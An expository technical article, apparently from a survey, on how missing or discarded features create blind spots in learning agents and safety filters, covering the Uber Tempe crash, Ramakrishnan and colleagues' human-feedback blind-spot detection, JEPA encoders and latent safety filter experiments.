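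This method was tested on Frozen Lake, a grid in which part of the ice is unsafe. The model learned by imitating experts who always knew where the unsafe patch was, but the model could see the patch only half the time. When the patch was hidden, the method rejected shortcuts that might cross it and chose a safe route, although the training data contained no accidents. It could do this because the experts' routes on any one map all avoided the same patch. A car that has encountered only harmless white vehicles has no such evidence, because both outcomes in every pair it could collect are safe.

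The third exception occurs when a visible feature correlates with the hidden one. Ramakrishnan and colleagues' methods for finding blind spots with human feedback explicitly assume that blind spots correlate with features the agent has, rather than occurring at random. If one in 20 of the largest white vehicles is an ambulance, and hardly any of the smaller ones are, the car can ask for help with the largest and drive normally past the rest. It still needs someone to point out the first few ambulances, because it can't tell from size alone that anything is wrong.

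### A death in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. The car was driving itself along an established test route, with a human operator on board to take over in an emergency. It was not exploring, but the accident is a well-documented case of a driving system whose description of the world left out something important. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the accident, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs what the system recorded.

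| Seconds before impact | What the system classified her as | Where it predicted she would go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction, not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Staying still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Staying still |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object in turn | Staying still, or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Staying still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
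| 1.5 | Unknown object | Staying still, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The system never classified her as a pedestrian. The NTSB attributes this to her crossing where there was no crosswalk and to a design that did not consider jaywalking pedestrians. The software also discarded an object's earlier positions each time it changed the classification, so it kept treating her as a new object and could not use her steady walk across the road to predict where she was going.

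By 1.2 seconds before impact, the car could avoid her only by braking harder than its design allowed. The system then held back from braking for one second, a delay Uber had added to prevent false alarms, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

Uber's fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times. None of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents the NTSB lists for Uber's self-driving test cars involved hitting a pedestrian. That record provided little evidence about the risk to someone crossing the road outside a crosswalk at night.

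Unlike in the ambulance example, the sensors in Tempe did detect the woman, and the changing classifications were a sign that something was wrong. A more cautious design could have slowed down in response. Uber later simulated the scene with software from September 2018, which identified her as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time to avoid her.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by a mobile phone, not the software, as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. The operator was there to recognise what the software could not, but looked down about six seconds before impact, just before the radar first detected the woman, and did not look up again for five seconds. An attentive operator would probably have had time to prevent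 the crash or make it less severe.

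## Finding blind spots with human feedback

The operator in the Uber car was there to step in when the software went wrong. When a supervisor steps in, the agent also gets information that its own observations lack, because someone who could see more has rejected its action in a situation that looked ordinary to it. Ramakrishnan and colleagues use this information to find blind spots. Their agent learns a policy in a simulator, then uses a limited number of labels from an oracle in the real environment to learn which of its observations are blind spots. After that, it asks for help whenever it encounters one.

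The method does not change the policy, because no retraining would let the car treat ambulances differently from other large white vehicles. The car can use a map of its blind spots to leave doubtful cases to someone better informed, and drive normally the rest of the time.

### Two games with a hidden feature

The researchers tested the method on two simple video games. The agent learned each game in one version, then played a changed version that stood in for the real world. In the changed version, the right action depended on something the agent couldn't observe.

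In Catcher, a fruit falls straight down while the agent moves a paddle along the bottom of the screen. The agent observes the positions of the paddle and the fruit, and in training it earns more the closer the paddle is to the spot below the fruit. In the "real" version, some of the fruits on the right half of the screen are bad. The agent earns more by staying away from these, and it loses 100 points if it is directly under one. It doesn't observe the type of fruit, so it moves toward good and bad fruits alike.

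In Flappy Bird, the agent flies a bird through gaps between pipes. It observes the heights of the pipes, its own height and speed, and the distance to the next gap. It earns 10 points for each gap and loses 10 for a crash. In training, it learns to fly high before swooping down. In the "real" version, this strategy still works for steel pipes, but flying high near copper pipes loses 100 points, supposedly because of strong winds. The agent can't observe what the pipes are made of.

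The oracle was another program, trained on the real version of the game with the hidden feature included. It had a value for every action, so it could measure how much worse the agent's choice was than the best one. A strict oracle accepted only the best action, while a lenient one ranked all possible mistakes by this difference and also accepted the mildest 95% in Catcher and 70% in Flappy Bird.

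### What a label proves

The oracle judges an action in the true state, but the agent can only record the label under its own observation. Suppose a fruit is falling two columns to the right of the paddle, and the agent plans to move right. The label is "acceptable" if the fruit is good and may be "unacceptable" if it is bad, but the agent records both under the same observation because it can't tell the two fruits apart. A single "unacceptable" label proves a blind spot, but no number of "acceptable" labels can rule one out, because the next fruit could be bad.

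This holds when the oracle judges the agent's own action, as it does with corrections. The oracle watches the agent act, and if the agent chooses an unacceptable action, the oracle stops it and supplies a different one. If the oracle doesn't intervene, the action is treated as acceptable.

With demonstrations, the oracle performs the task and the agent compares each action with the one it would have taken. A match shows that the agent's action was acceptable, but a mismatch is ambiguous. A robot that would have passed a chair on the left learns little from a person who passes it on the right, because both sides may be acceptable. The researchers also tested a variant in which the oracle reviews every mismatch afterwards and judges whether the agent's action would have been acceptable.

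### Combining labels that conflict

To turn a pile of conflicting labels into one estimate per observation, Ramakrishnan and colleagues use the Dawid–Skene algorithm, a statistical method from 1979 for estimating how often observers make errors. It works without knowing any of the right answers:

1. For each observation, the algorithm takes the share of "unacceptable" labels as a first guess at the probability that it is a blind spot.
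2. From these guesses, it estimates the overall share of blind spots, $\alpha$, and two rates: how often a blind spot gets an "unacceptable" label, $q$, and how often a safe observation gets one, $r$.
3. It uses those three numbers to recalculate the probability for each observation. With $u$ "unacceptable" and $a$ "acceptable" labels, this is

$$P(\text{blind spot}) = \frac{\alpha\, q^u (1-q)^a}{\alpha\, q^u (1-q)^a + (1-\alpha)\, r^u (1-r)^a}$$

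4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

For corrections and reviewed demonstrations, the researchers set $r$ to zero, because a safe observation can never get an "unacceptable" label. A single such label makes the probability of a blind spot 1, as the definition requires. Robohub's article for general readers, *Identifying artificial intelligence blind spots*, describes an agent that acts acceptably 90% of the time in some situation. A majority vote would call that situation safe, but the algorithm can still label it a blind spot.

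When all the labels are "acceptable", each one lowers the probability that the observation is a blind spot. If a fifth of observations are blind spots and a blind spot gets an "unacceptable" label 30% of the time, the formula gives the following:

| "Acceptable" labels, with no "unacceptable" ones | Probability of a blind spot |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 15% |
| 5 | 4% |
| 10 | 0.7% |

The algorithm uses the same $q$ for every blind spot, which is a weakness when some dangers are much rarer than others. If one large white vehicle in 1,000 is an ambulance on call, ten "acceptable" labels in a row will happen 99% of the time, so they are almost no evidence of safety. An algorithm that has learned $q = 0.3$ from more common dangers would still lower the probability of a blind spot to 0.7%.

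### From labels to requests for help

The oracle can label only some of the observations, so Ramakrishnan and colleagues train a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, to predict from the agent's features whether an unlabelled observation is a blind spot. Blind spots are rare, so a classifier could be right most of the time by calling everything safe. The researchers therefore repeat the blind-spot examples until both classes are equally common in the training data.

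That makes the classifier flag too many observations. To correct for this, they hold back 30% of the data and set the threshold so that the classifier flags the same share of it as Dawid–Skene estimated to be blind spots. When the finished agent meets an observation that scores above the threshold, it queries the oracle for the best action, takes it and returns to its own policy.

### Where the labels come from matters most

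The researchers scored the classifier by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged observations that are blind spots) and recall (the share of blind spots that it flags). A perfect classifier scores 1. For comparison, they also collected labels in randomly chosen states. These are the results for Catcher, where "unseen" means observations for which the agent had received no labels.

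| Source of labels | Strict oracle, seen | Strict oracle, unseen | Lenient oracle, seen | Lenient oracle, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random states, action judged | 0.996 | 0.994 | 0.825 | 0.700 |
| Random states, action compared | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.837 | 0.833 |
| Demonstrations, mismatches reviewed | 0.476 | 0.453 | 0.084 | 0.152 |
| Demonstrations, action compared | 0.487 | 0.477 | 0.209 | 0.274 |
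| Corrections | 0.478 | 0.461 | 0.636 | 0.520 |

The classifier was almost perfect with random states and a strict oracle, even when the labels came from ambiguous comparisons. So the algorithm can recover blind spots from noisy labels if they cover every kind of situation evenly. But as the researchers point out, people don't give feedback in randomly chosen states, and doing so with a real car would mean starting some trials in the middle of an emergency. With the kinds of feedback people do give, the classifier never scored above 0.52 on unseen observations.

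Corrections differ more clearly from demonstrations when the oracle is lenient. A good player moves away from a bad fruit as soon as it appears, so a demonstration contains hardly any states near one. During corrections, the agent follows its own policy towards the fruit, and the lenient oracle lets it get fairly close before intervening, so the labels cover states the agent visits. A strict oracle intervenes at the first deviation from the best action, which makes corrections much like demonstrations.

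Dawid–Skene's advantage over a majority vote was also smaller with demonstrations. It clearly did better on randomly chosen states, but it did no better with demonstrations from a lenient oracle.

### Does asking for help prevent the harm?

A classifier with a poor F1 score can still lead an agent to query the oracle at the right moments, so the researchers also tested agents that could query the oracle during play. In Flappy Bird, they compared these agents with one that always queried the oracle and one that never did.

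| Agent | Reward, strict oracle | Share of steps asking | Reward, lenient oracle | Share of steps asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always asks | 12.69 | 100% | 12.66 | 100% |
| Never asks | −318.77 | 0% | −316.17 | 0% |
| Demonstrations, mismatches reviewed | −151.15 | 25% | −373.46 | 5% |
| Demonstrations, action compared | −197.84 | 20% | −186.46 | 23% |
| Corrections | −147.21 | 21% | −125.44 | 14% |

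After corrections from a lenient oracle, the agent asked 14% of the time and closed 58% of the gap in score between never asking and always asking. That is a good improvement for so few questions, but it doesn't make the agent safe, because the remaining shortfall of 138 points is larger than the 100-point penalty for flying high near copper. The classifiers treated a needless question and a missed blind spot as equally bad. A lower threshold would have reduced the danger but led to more questions.

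Reviewed demonstrations gave the worst result, although their labels were more accurate than those from plain comparison. Near a copper pipe, the oracle flies low from the start, while the agent would begin to climb. When it reviews the agent's choice, a lenient oracle accepts the start of the climb because it isn't yet dangerous. The agent records those observations as safe and climbs without asking. It then reaches heights that no demonstration covered, where it still doesn't ask. This explains why the agent did badly, but not why it did worse than one that never asked. The reported rewards have no margins of error, so that difference could be chance.

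Without the review, every mismatch counts as a warning, including the harmless ones. These false alarms occur at the edge of familiar territory, so the agent queries the oracle as soon as it is about to climb. The oracle keeps it low, and it never reaches the heights for which it has no labels.

### Warnings about places the agent never reached

Corrections also leave a gap in the data, because the oracle steers the agent away before it reaches the most dangerous states. In Catcher, the corrected agent had no labels for the area just below a bad fruit, so it didn't ask for help when a game began there.

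To test this explanation, Ramakrishnan and colleagues let the agent collect labels without any intervention in their 2020 extension of the study. The oracle still judged every action but never stopped one, so the agent went all the way into danger and got labels there. It then did much better in the later games with the oracle on call. Nobody could collect data this way with a real car, so the researchers looked for a safe substitute:

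1. From the correction data, the agent estimates a transition model, which is a simple world model.
2. After each "unacceptable" label, it uses the model to predict where it would have gone over the next few steps if the oracle had not intervened.
3. It gives those predicted observations "unacceptable" labels too.

In Catcher, this worked about as well as collecting labels without intervention, and in Flappy Bird, it brought the agent's reward closer to that of an agent that always asks. Some of the added labels may fall on safe places and cause needless questions, which the researchers consider acceptable. Adding corrections to a fixed set of demonstrations (250 labels in Catcher and 1,000 in Flappy Bird) also gave better results than the demonstrations alone.

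Both games suit this remedy because the hidden feature changes the penalty but not the motion. A bad fruit falls exactly like a good one, so the agent can predict where it would have gone without knowing which kind it was. Wax, however, changes how the robot on the landing moves. If someone grabs the robot as it slides towards the stairs, a transition model learned mostly on ordinary floors will predict that it would have stopped a metre from the edge, so the added warnings won't cover that last metre.

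A more recent method spreads human corrections forward in a similar way. In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) show a supervisor the path that a simulated car is about to take. If the supervisor takes over, the algorithm trains the policy as if the human's action would also have been better than the car's in each of the next few predicted states. After 10,000 training steps with a real person supervising, the car completed 76% of test drives, compared with 46% for the next-best method. The person had control for 29% of the training steps.

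Cai and colleagues got the best results by spreading each correction over four steps, or 0.4 seconds. Beyond that, the extra labels became less accurate, because the right response may change within a second. Their experiment used a real human and supports propagating corrections, but it doesn't test missing features. The retrained policy would still give the same action in two states that look the same to the car.

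### Imperfect teachers

The oracle in the original study played perfectly, but people make mistakes. In the 2020 paper, the researchers also tried a demonstrator that picked at random among acceptable actions, and an agent that hadn't finished learning in the simulator. These are the results for demonstrations in Catcher with 50,000 labels.

| Demonstrator | Agent's training | Observations Dawid–Skene classed correctly | F1, unseen | Reward | Share of steps asking |
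|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Complete | 48% | 0.258 | 44.9 | 29% |
| Acceptable | Complete | 93% | 0.396 | −9.7 | 15% |
| Optimal | Incomplete | 39% | 0.332 | 53.9 | 51% |
| Acceptable | Incomplete | 94% | 0.295 | 17.7 | 9% |

A less perfect demonstrator almost doubled the algorithm's accuracy. When both players are optimal, their moves always match on the left half of the screen, where there are no bad fruits. On the right, they sometimes differ even in safe states. Dawid–Skene then splits the observations into those that never have a mismatch and those that sometimes do, instead of into safe and dangerous ones. If the demonstrator varies its moves everywhere, all the safe observations have some mismatches, and the blind spots stand out because they have many more.

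The agent still earned less reward with the more varied data, because Dawid–Skene underestimated how common blind spots were. This set the alarm threshold too high, so the agent asked for help too rarely. The classifier itself had become much better at ranking observations by danger, and its area under the ROC curve (where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) rose from 0.6 to 0.96. When the researchers used a third of the labels for optimal demonstrations to set the threshold, and the rest for varied ones to train the classifier, the agent earned more than with varied demonstrations alone.

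Relaxing both assumptions improved the labels and F1 but lowered the reward from 44.9 to 17.7, so the abstract's report that it helped the models perform better is only partly true. Even the 17.7 slightly overstates how well the relaxed version did, since a half-trained agent is less likely to run under bad fruit to begin with.

Real people also react slowly. The simulated oracle labelled the right action instantly. If a person takes half a second to react to a robot moving at 2 m/s, the robot will have travelled a metre before the label is attached. Ramakrishnan and colleagues left this problem, along with tests on real users, to future work. A person also couldn't easily supply 50,000 labels for a game with three numbers in each observation.

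### When the human has blind spots too

*Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2019) drops the assumption that the human helper has no blind spots. In its driving game, the agent has never encountered an ambulance and the human is bad at driving near trucks. The goal is to give control to whichever is safer at each moment.

This agent has sensors that could reveal an ambulance, but it learned to ignore them because the simulator had no ambulances. The method looks for such neglected features by training a model to predict the human's actions from everything the agent can sense. It keeps a feature only if adding it to the agent's usual features improves the prediction. When the human and the agent act differently, the method treats the difference as a sign of an agent blind spot if a neglected feature is present, and as human error otherwise.

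To find the human's blind spots, the method returns to the simulator, where it assumes the agent acts optimally. It marks states where the human's predicted action would be much worse than the agent's. Two classifiers then estimate how likely the agent and the human are to have a blind spot, and whichever is less likely to have one drives.

In both of the study's games, this came close to the best possible division of control and did much better than either the human or the agent alone. Selecting features was essential. In one test, the trees were green in the simulator and red in the real version, a difference irrelevant to driving. Without the selection step, the system treated red trees as a sign of danger and always gave the human control.

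These experiments again used a program in place of a human. The method also can't help when the agent and the human share a blind spot, for example when the agent ignores wax and the human hasn't noticed it.

### A danger needs a visible trace

The assumption that blind spots correlate with visible features holds by design in Catcher, because bad fruits fall only on the right and the agent can see where each fruit is. Similarly, if cleaners wax only the floors in the east wing, the landing robot can learn to ask only there. But if they might wax any floor, every fast approach to the stairs is a blind spot, and a robot with a correct map will ask every time.

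How much human feedback helps depends on how well the agent's features pick up what it would otherwise miss. Ramakrishnan and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car with a noisy feature that detects 30% of ambulances. The car could learn to hand over control for those, but it would need another clue for the remaining 70%.

### Working out which feature is missing

A blind-spot map shows where an agent needs help but not what it fails to see. This matters for the repair because an agent that lacks a feature needs a better sensor, while a careless one needs more training. *A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors* (Ramakrishnan, Unhelkar and colleagues, 2021) describes a method meant to distinguish these two causes by observing the mistakes of an actor, which can be a program or a person.

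Their model has two unknowns. One is a list $b$ with a 1 for every feature the actor can't see and a 0 for every feature it can. The other is a noise level $\eta$, the share of the time the actor does something at random. After watching the actions $D$, the observer calculates

$$P(b,\eta \mid D) \propto P(b)\,P(\eta) \prod_i \sum_s P(s \mid o_i)\; \pi^*(a_i \mid s, \eta)$$

Here $o_i$ is the true state $i$ without the features in $b$, and $s$ ranges over the full states the actor might take it for. The last term is the probability of the observed action $a_i$ if the actor believes the state is $s$ and acts optimally except for random slips. A list of missing features scores well if the actor's apparent mistakes would be sensible choices for someone who can't see those features. For example, a colour-blind actor's errors cluster around objects of the wrong colour instead of being spread over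 all situations like random slips.

The first test of the method used a program that had to collect green objects and avoid red ones but couldn't see colour. The program also acted at random 10% of the time. After 100 actions, the method gave a 70% probability to the correct answer, that only colour was missing. It badly overestimated the rate of random actions, at 40%. But a version that assumed almost no randomness was worse at finding the blind spot, because it had to attribute every random mistake to another missing feature.

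In the second test, real people had two minutes to study a menu of three dishes and then prepared 25 dishes from memory in a mock kitchen where salt and sugar looked the same. About 24% of their 2,420 actions were wrong, with 7 percentage points from mixing up salt and sugar and 17 from other errors. The method had to infer which ingredients, up to three of the 14, each person couldn't identify. It was right about 30% of the time, compared with about 0.2% for guessing among the 470 possible answers.

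That is far better than chance, in data where most of the mistakes had other causes, but the diagnosis is still wrong in about seven cases out of ten. The people in this study were also the ones with the blind spots, so the study doesn't show how well people would do as oracles. The observer also has to know the full list of features and the best action in every state, so the method can pick out fruit type only if someone has already put it on the list.

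### Robots that ask about features

In later work, robots learn from people's movements instead of labels, and mostly learn what people want, not what state the world is in. Missing features cause similar problems. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a person who shows a robot arm how to carry a cup of coffee across a table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright, and the cup's distance from a laptop varies between demonstrations. The robot can't tell whether the laptop doesn't matter or the person just wasn't thinking about it.

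Merker and colleagues' method compares how much each feature varies across the demonstrations with how much it varies in simulations where the robot either takes that feature into account or ignores it. If the demonstrations seem to ignore a feature, the robot names it in plain words and asks for new demonstrations that take it into account. In a study with a real robot arm, people gave more informative demonstrations after such an explanation than without guidance. However, Merker and colleagues assume that the relevant features are already on the robot's list, which a language model can help draw up.

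A robot can sometimes detect that its list of features is incomplete. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), the robot estimates how well any combination of its known features can explain what a person does. When the demonstrator wanted to keep a cup close to the table, the robot had a feature for this and identified the aim even from a slightly clumsy demonstration. When the demonstrator wanted to keep the cup away from a person's body, the robot had no feature for that, so no combination fitted and its confidence stayed low. Low confidence can suggest that a feature is missing, but it doesn't show which one, and a very clumsy demonstration of a familiar aim could also cause it.

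*Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (2020) goes further and changes the representation. If a robot lacks a feature that its supervisor uses, the supervisor can approve an action one day and veto it the next in what seems to be the same situation. The system uses this apparent inconsistency to identify the missing feature and add it to the robot's description of the state. This made the robot's model more accurate and its operating cost lower than with the fixed description.

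## When a learned representation leaves out the danger

In the blind-spot studies, a designer chose the agent's features, and someone who identified a missing feature could add it. A robot that works from camera images has no such hand-picked features. Its encoder, a neural network trained on recorded images, compresses each image into a latent state of perhaps a few hundred numbers, none of which is labelled "wet floor". The latent state can leave out a danger because the camera didn't record it, as with the temperature of a pan, or because the encoder discarded it.

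### What image training rewards

Many world models learn by reconstruction. An encoder compresses an image, a second network rebuilds it, and training reduces the error summed over all the pixels. Suppose the landing robot's images have 4,096 pixels (64 by 64), and a wet patch by the stairs covers 40 of them. Leaving out the patch adds a squared error of 0.1 on each of those 40 pixels, or 4 in total. If the average error on the other 4,056 pixels is 0.01, they add about 41. Cutting the error on the rest of the image by 10% therefore lowers the total about as much as reconstructing the wet patch perfectly.

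*TaskSense* (2026) reports that such models do substantially worse at their tasks when the objects that matter fill only a small part of the image. It proposes filtering the image for task-relevant parts before encoding it. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that a feature can be irrelevant to the task's reward and still matter for safety. For example, if a robot is rewarded only for crossing the landing quickly, the wet patch may not affect its reward until it slips.

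Some newer models don't rebuild images at all. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) predicts the next latent state from the current one and the action, and training minimises

$$\|P(E(o_t), a_t) - E(o_{t+1})\|^2$$

where $E$ is the encoder, $P$ the predictor, $o_t$ the observation and $a_t$ the action. Because the encoder also produces the target, it can lower the error by leaving out whatever is hard to predict. If it gave every image the same latent state, the error would be zero. Designers prevent this with a second training term that keeps the latent states spread out.

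That second term doesn't ensure that the encoder keeps the information a controller needs. Toso, LeCun and colleagues prove in *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (2026) that training can reach its minimum while the encoder discards every unstable mode. An unstable mode is a direction in which a small disturbance grows unless a controller corrects it. Suppose a machine has a vibration that halves at every step and a lean that grows by 10%. An encoder that keeps only the vibration, suitably rescaled, can satisfy both training terms perfectly. But a lean of 1 millimetre grows to 117 millimetres in 50 steps, and a controller that receives only the vibration can't correct it.

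The proof shows that this can happen but doesn't establish how often. It happened in two small test systems, one of them a simplified cart-pole, where controllers built on the learned models failed to stabilise the system. Toso and colleagues therefore also train the model to work out which actions the robot took between two latent states. They prove that, for linear systems, doing this exactly requires the encoder to keep every direction the actions can influence in that time. But the landing robot's actions don't influence where the floor is wet, so this training doesn't directly teach the encoder to keep the patch.

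### A block that the encoder dropped

Mootz and colleagues used a world model with this extra training in a simulated maze, where a planner pushes a ball past a block to a goal. Separate sensors give the ball's position and speed, but the block appears only in the camera image. To test whether the latent state recorded the block, they made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was safe in one scene and caused a collision in the other. The distance between the latent states within a pair was typically about a hundred-thousandth of the distance between latent states from different pairs. The model could work out the pushes from the ball's motion without recording where the block was.

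The researchers then compared three ways of using safety labels, with conformal prediction setting each filter to accept about 2% of hazardous actions.

| What the safety labels train | Scene pairs told apart | All hazards accepted | Block hazards accepted | Safe actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A classifier on the finished world model | 0% | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30% |
| The world model itself, as an extra training term | 10% | 2.1% | 11.6% | 32% |
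| A separate encoder, trained on the labels alone | 86% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16% |

All three filters came close to the 2% target overall, but the first accepted 15% of the hazards caused by the block. It caught nearly all the others, which were collisions with walls. It also refused almost twice as many safe actions as the filter with its own encoder.

With the separate encoder's filter, the planner got the ball to 72% of the reachable goals, the same as with no filter, compared with 39% and 32% for the other two filters. Collisions with the block fell from 11% of episodes to 1%, although this filter allowed more wall collisions than the other two (6% of episodes, against 1% or less). The comparison comes from one maze and one world model, but it shows that safety labels can have little effect when they are a small part of a larger training objective.

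A second encoder can recover the block because the block is in the picture. It can't recover something the camera never recorded.

### The vehicle that stayed on the hot plate

Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, built latent safety filters for dangers that an ordinary camera hardly shows. These filters check actions against a learned world model. They began with a simulated vehicle on a round hot plate. The vehicle heats up on the plate and cools down off it, and its heat must not exceed 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. An infrared image shows the heat directly, but an ordinary image doesn't show it while the vehicle is on the plate. An overheated vehicle looks burnt only after it drives off, and it keeps looking burnt as it cools.

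The researchers recorded 4,000 random drives and trained two world models, one on camera images alone and one on camera and infrared images. They then placed the vehicle, cool and stationary, on the plate. With infrared, the filter made the vehicle accelerate off the plate before it overheated. The camera-only filter made it stay until it overheated. The camera had shown burnt vehicles only after they left the plate, so leaving looked dangerous and staying looked safe.

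This fault differs from the one in Seo and colleagues' car, whose model had no recordings of crashes into one of the obstacles. The hot-plate recordings included correctly labeled overheated vehicles, but these looked the same as cool vehicles on the plate, so identical images carried opposite labels.

### Heating wax with a real robot

In a hardware test, a robot arm held a pan of wax on a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72°C. Kim and colleagues trained the world models on 180 recordings of a person remotely moving the arm only up and down. An infrared camera on the wrist provided the labels. In ordinary images, the only clue to the temperature was how much wax had visibly melted.

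They compared three filters. The first used only the ordinary camera, and the second used both the ordinary and infrared cameras. The third received only ordinary images, but its world model had to reconstruct both kinds of image during training, so the robot didn't need the infrared camera afterwards.

Each filter ran 20 times. The robot's ordinary policy held the pan on the hotplate, so only the filter could prevent overheating. The temperatures below are converted from the reported infrared brightness, on a scale from 57°C to 77°C.

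| Filter | Trials with a lift | 95% confidence interval | Temperature at intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary camera only | 15% | 4% to 39% | 68.7°C ± 6.1 |
| Ordinary and infrared cameras | 100% | 80% to 100% | 70.9°C ± 1.5 |
| Ordinary camera, infrared in training | 100% | 80% to 100% | 67.4°C ± 4.2 |

The camera-only filter intervened about 2°C earlier, on average, than the filter with infrared. There was usually time to save the wax, but in 17 of 20 trials the camera-only filter's fallback policy left the pan on the hotplate. A more cautious threshold would only have triggered the same wrong action sooner.

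Its world model's predictions help explain why. Given the actions from a recording in which the pan was lifted safely, the camera-only model still predicted that the wax would overheat. If the model predicts a bad outcome whether the pan is lifted or left, the fallback policy gains little by lifting it.

The filter trained with infrared still couldn't measure the temperature, so it intervened earlier than necessary and at more variable temperatures. But its model had apparently learned that lifting the pan reduces the danger. Kim and colleagues can't say whether the filter improved because its latent state was better or because it predicted the effects of actions better.

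A robot that always lifted the pan straight away would also have scored 100%, because every trial called for a lift. The result is good evidence that the extra training taught the filter which action to take, but the temperatures show that its timing was still poor.

### Measuring how much an image reveals

Kim and colleagues propose a diagnostic that engineers can compute before trusting a filter. Let $Y$ be the safety label and $X$ the observation. The entropy $H(Y)$ measures how uncertain the label is before anyone looks at the observation, and $H(Y \mid X)$ measures how uncertain it is afterwards. The share of the uncertainty that the observation removes is

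$$\frac{I(Y;X)}{H(Y)} = \frac{H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)}{H(Y)}$$

where $I(Y;X)$ is the mutual information between the two. A share of 0 means that the observation reveals nothing about safety, and 1 means that it settles the question.

A representation can support accurate predictions and still remove little of the uncertainty about danger. Suppose 10 of 100 images show overheated wax. The wax looks melted in 5 images, and 4 of those show overheating. The other 95 images include the remaining 6 overheated cases. Classifying wax as overheated only when it looks melted gives the right answer for 93 of the 100 images, but it misses 6 of the 10 dangerous cases and removes only about 23% of the uncertainty about whether the wax is overheated.

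On the real wax, the ordinary camera removed 0.22 of the uncertainty, the infrared camera 0.80, and both together 0.85. The accuracies were much closer, at 87% for the ordinary camera and 97% for infrared. The researchers got these figures by training a linear classifier on the encoder's output and measuring how well its probabilities predicted the labels. The result is a lower bound, so a low score could also mean that the classifier was too simple to find the information. The wax figures come from a small test set, a tenth of 40 recordings.

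The world model's predictions had seemed adequate by a more common measure. Over 16 predicted steps, the camera-only model scored an F1 of 0.93 for the simulated vehicle and 0.90 for the wax. These scores treat "safe" as the class to find. Because 90% of the wax cases were safe, a model that always answered "safe" would have scored 0.95 on them. If "unsafe" is the class to find, the F1 for the wax, calculated from the same published counts, is 0.50 for the camera-only model and 0.87 for the model with infrared. Nearly two thirds of the camera-only model's warnings were false alarms, including the one about the safe lift.

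Mutual information is also an incomplete measure, because it doesn't test whether the model can predict which action makes things better. The model trained with infrared scored only 0.15, lower than the camera-only model, although its filter lifted the pan every time. Mutual information measures how much an image reveals about present danger, and extra training can't increase that much if the camera doesn't record the danger.

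### Rice in an opaque bottle

A second experiment had the opposite problem: the camera showed failures but gave too little warning of them. A robot arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. Spilled rice is easy to see, so the camera removed 96% of the uncertainty about whether rice had spilled. But it couldn't show whether the bottle in the robot's closed hand was full. Kim and colleagues call this a prediction gap, and the missing temperature an estimation gap.

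In 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only model predicted a less than 20% chance of a spill for over half of the movements that caused one. A model that also used a touch sensor on the robot's finger made this mistake once. The researchers then used conformal prediction to lower the predicted risk at which each model's filter blocks a movement, so that the filter should allow only about 12% of the movements that cause a spill. This threshold had to be 24% for the model with touch and 2% for the camera-only model.

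| Filter | Poured from a full bottle | Poured from an empty bottle |
|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 14% | 18% |
| Camera and touch | 14% | 60% |

Both filters came close to the target with full bottles, but the camera-only filter blocked 82% of the harmless pours because it could hardly tell an empty bottle from a full one. Calibration can make up for missing information here because refusing to pour is always safe, unlike in the wax example, where doing nothing was the dangerous choice.

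### A failure with no prediction error

Engineers need labels or a better sensor to compute these diagnostics. Cao and Bansal's filter has the robot check its own predictions, which is more convenient, but *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) shows that such a check sometimes cannot detect the problem. Its example is a system whose latent model is exact and always indicates safety while the system itself becomes more and more dangerous.

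In a simple version, a machine stands still while a hidden fault grows by 10% a second. The model's latent state records only the machine's position. If the fault starts at 0.001 and the machine fails when it reaches 1, the machine fails after about 73 seconds. Throughout that time, the model correctly predicts that the machine won't move. An identical machine with no fault stays safe forever but produces exactly the same latent states and actions, so no monitor that sees only those can tell the two machines apart.

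The result holds only if the latent state contains no information about the hidden quantity, the quantity grows on its own, and the harm it can do is unlimited. If the quantity shrinks on its own, or if its effect on safety is bounded, a fixed safety margin can be enough. But to choose that margin, designers have to know something about the quantity their model leaves out.

### Feature collapse

An encoder can also erase the differences between ordinary and strange images, so novelty detectors that work on its output cannot tell them apart. This is called feature collapse. Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) studied it in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, which covers models that put a Gaussian process on top of a neural network's features. These models measure an image's distance from the training data by comparing features, so a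 strange image with the same features as a familiar one gets the same confidence.

The training objective encourages this because it includes a penalty that grows with the logarithm of the kernel matrix's determinant. For two images with kernel value $k$ between them, and ignoring noise, the determinant is $1 - k^2$. It falls from 0.75 when $k$ is 0.5 to about 0.02 when $k$ is 0.99, so the network can reduce the penalty by moving images closer together in its features.

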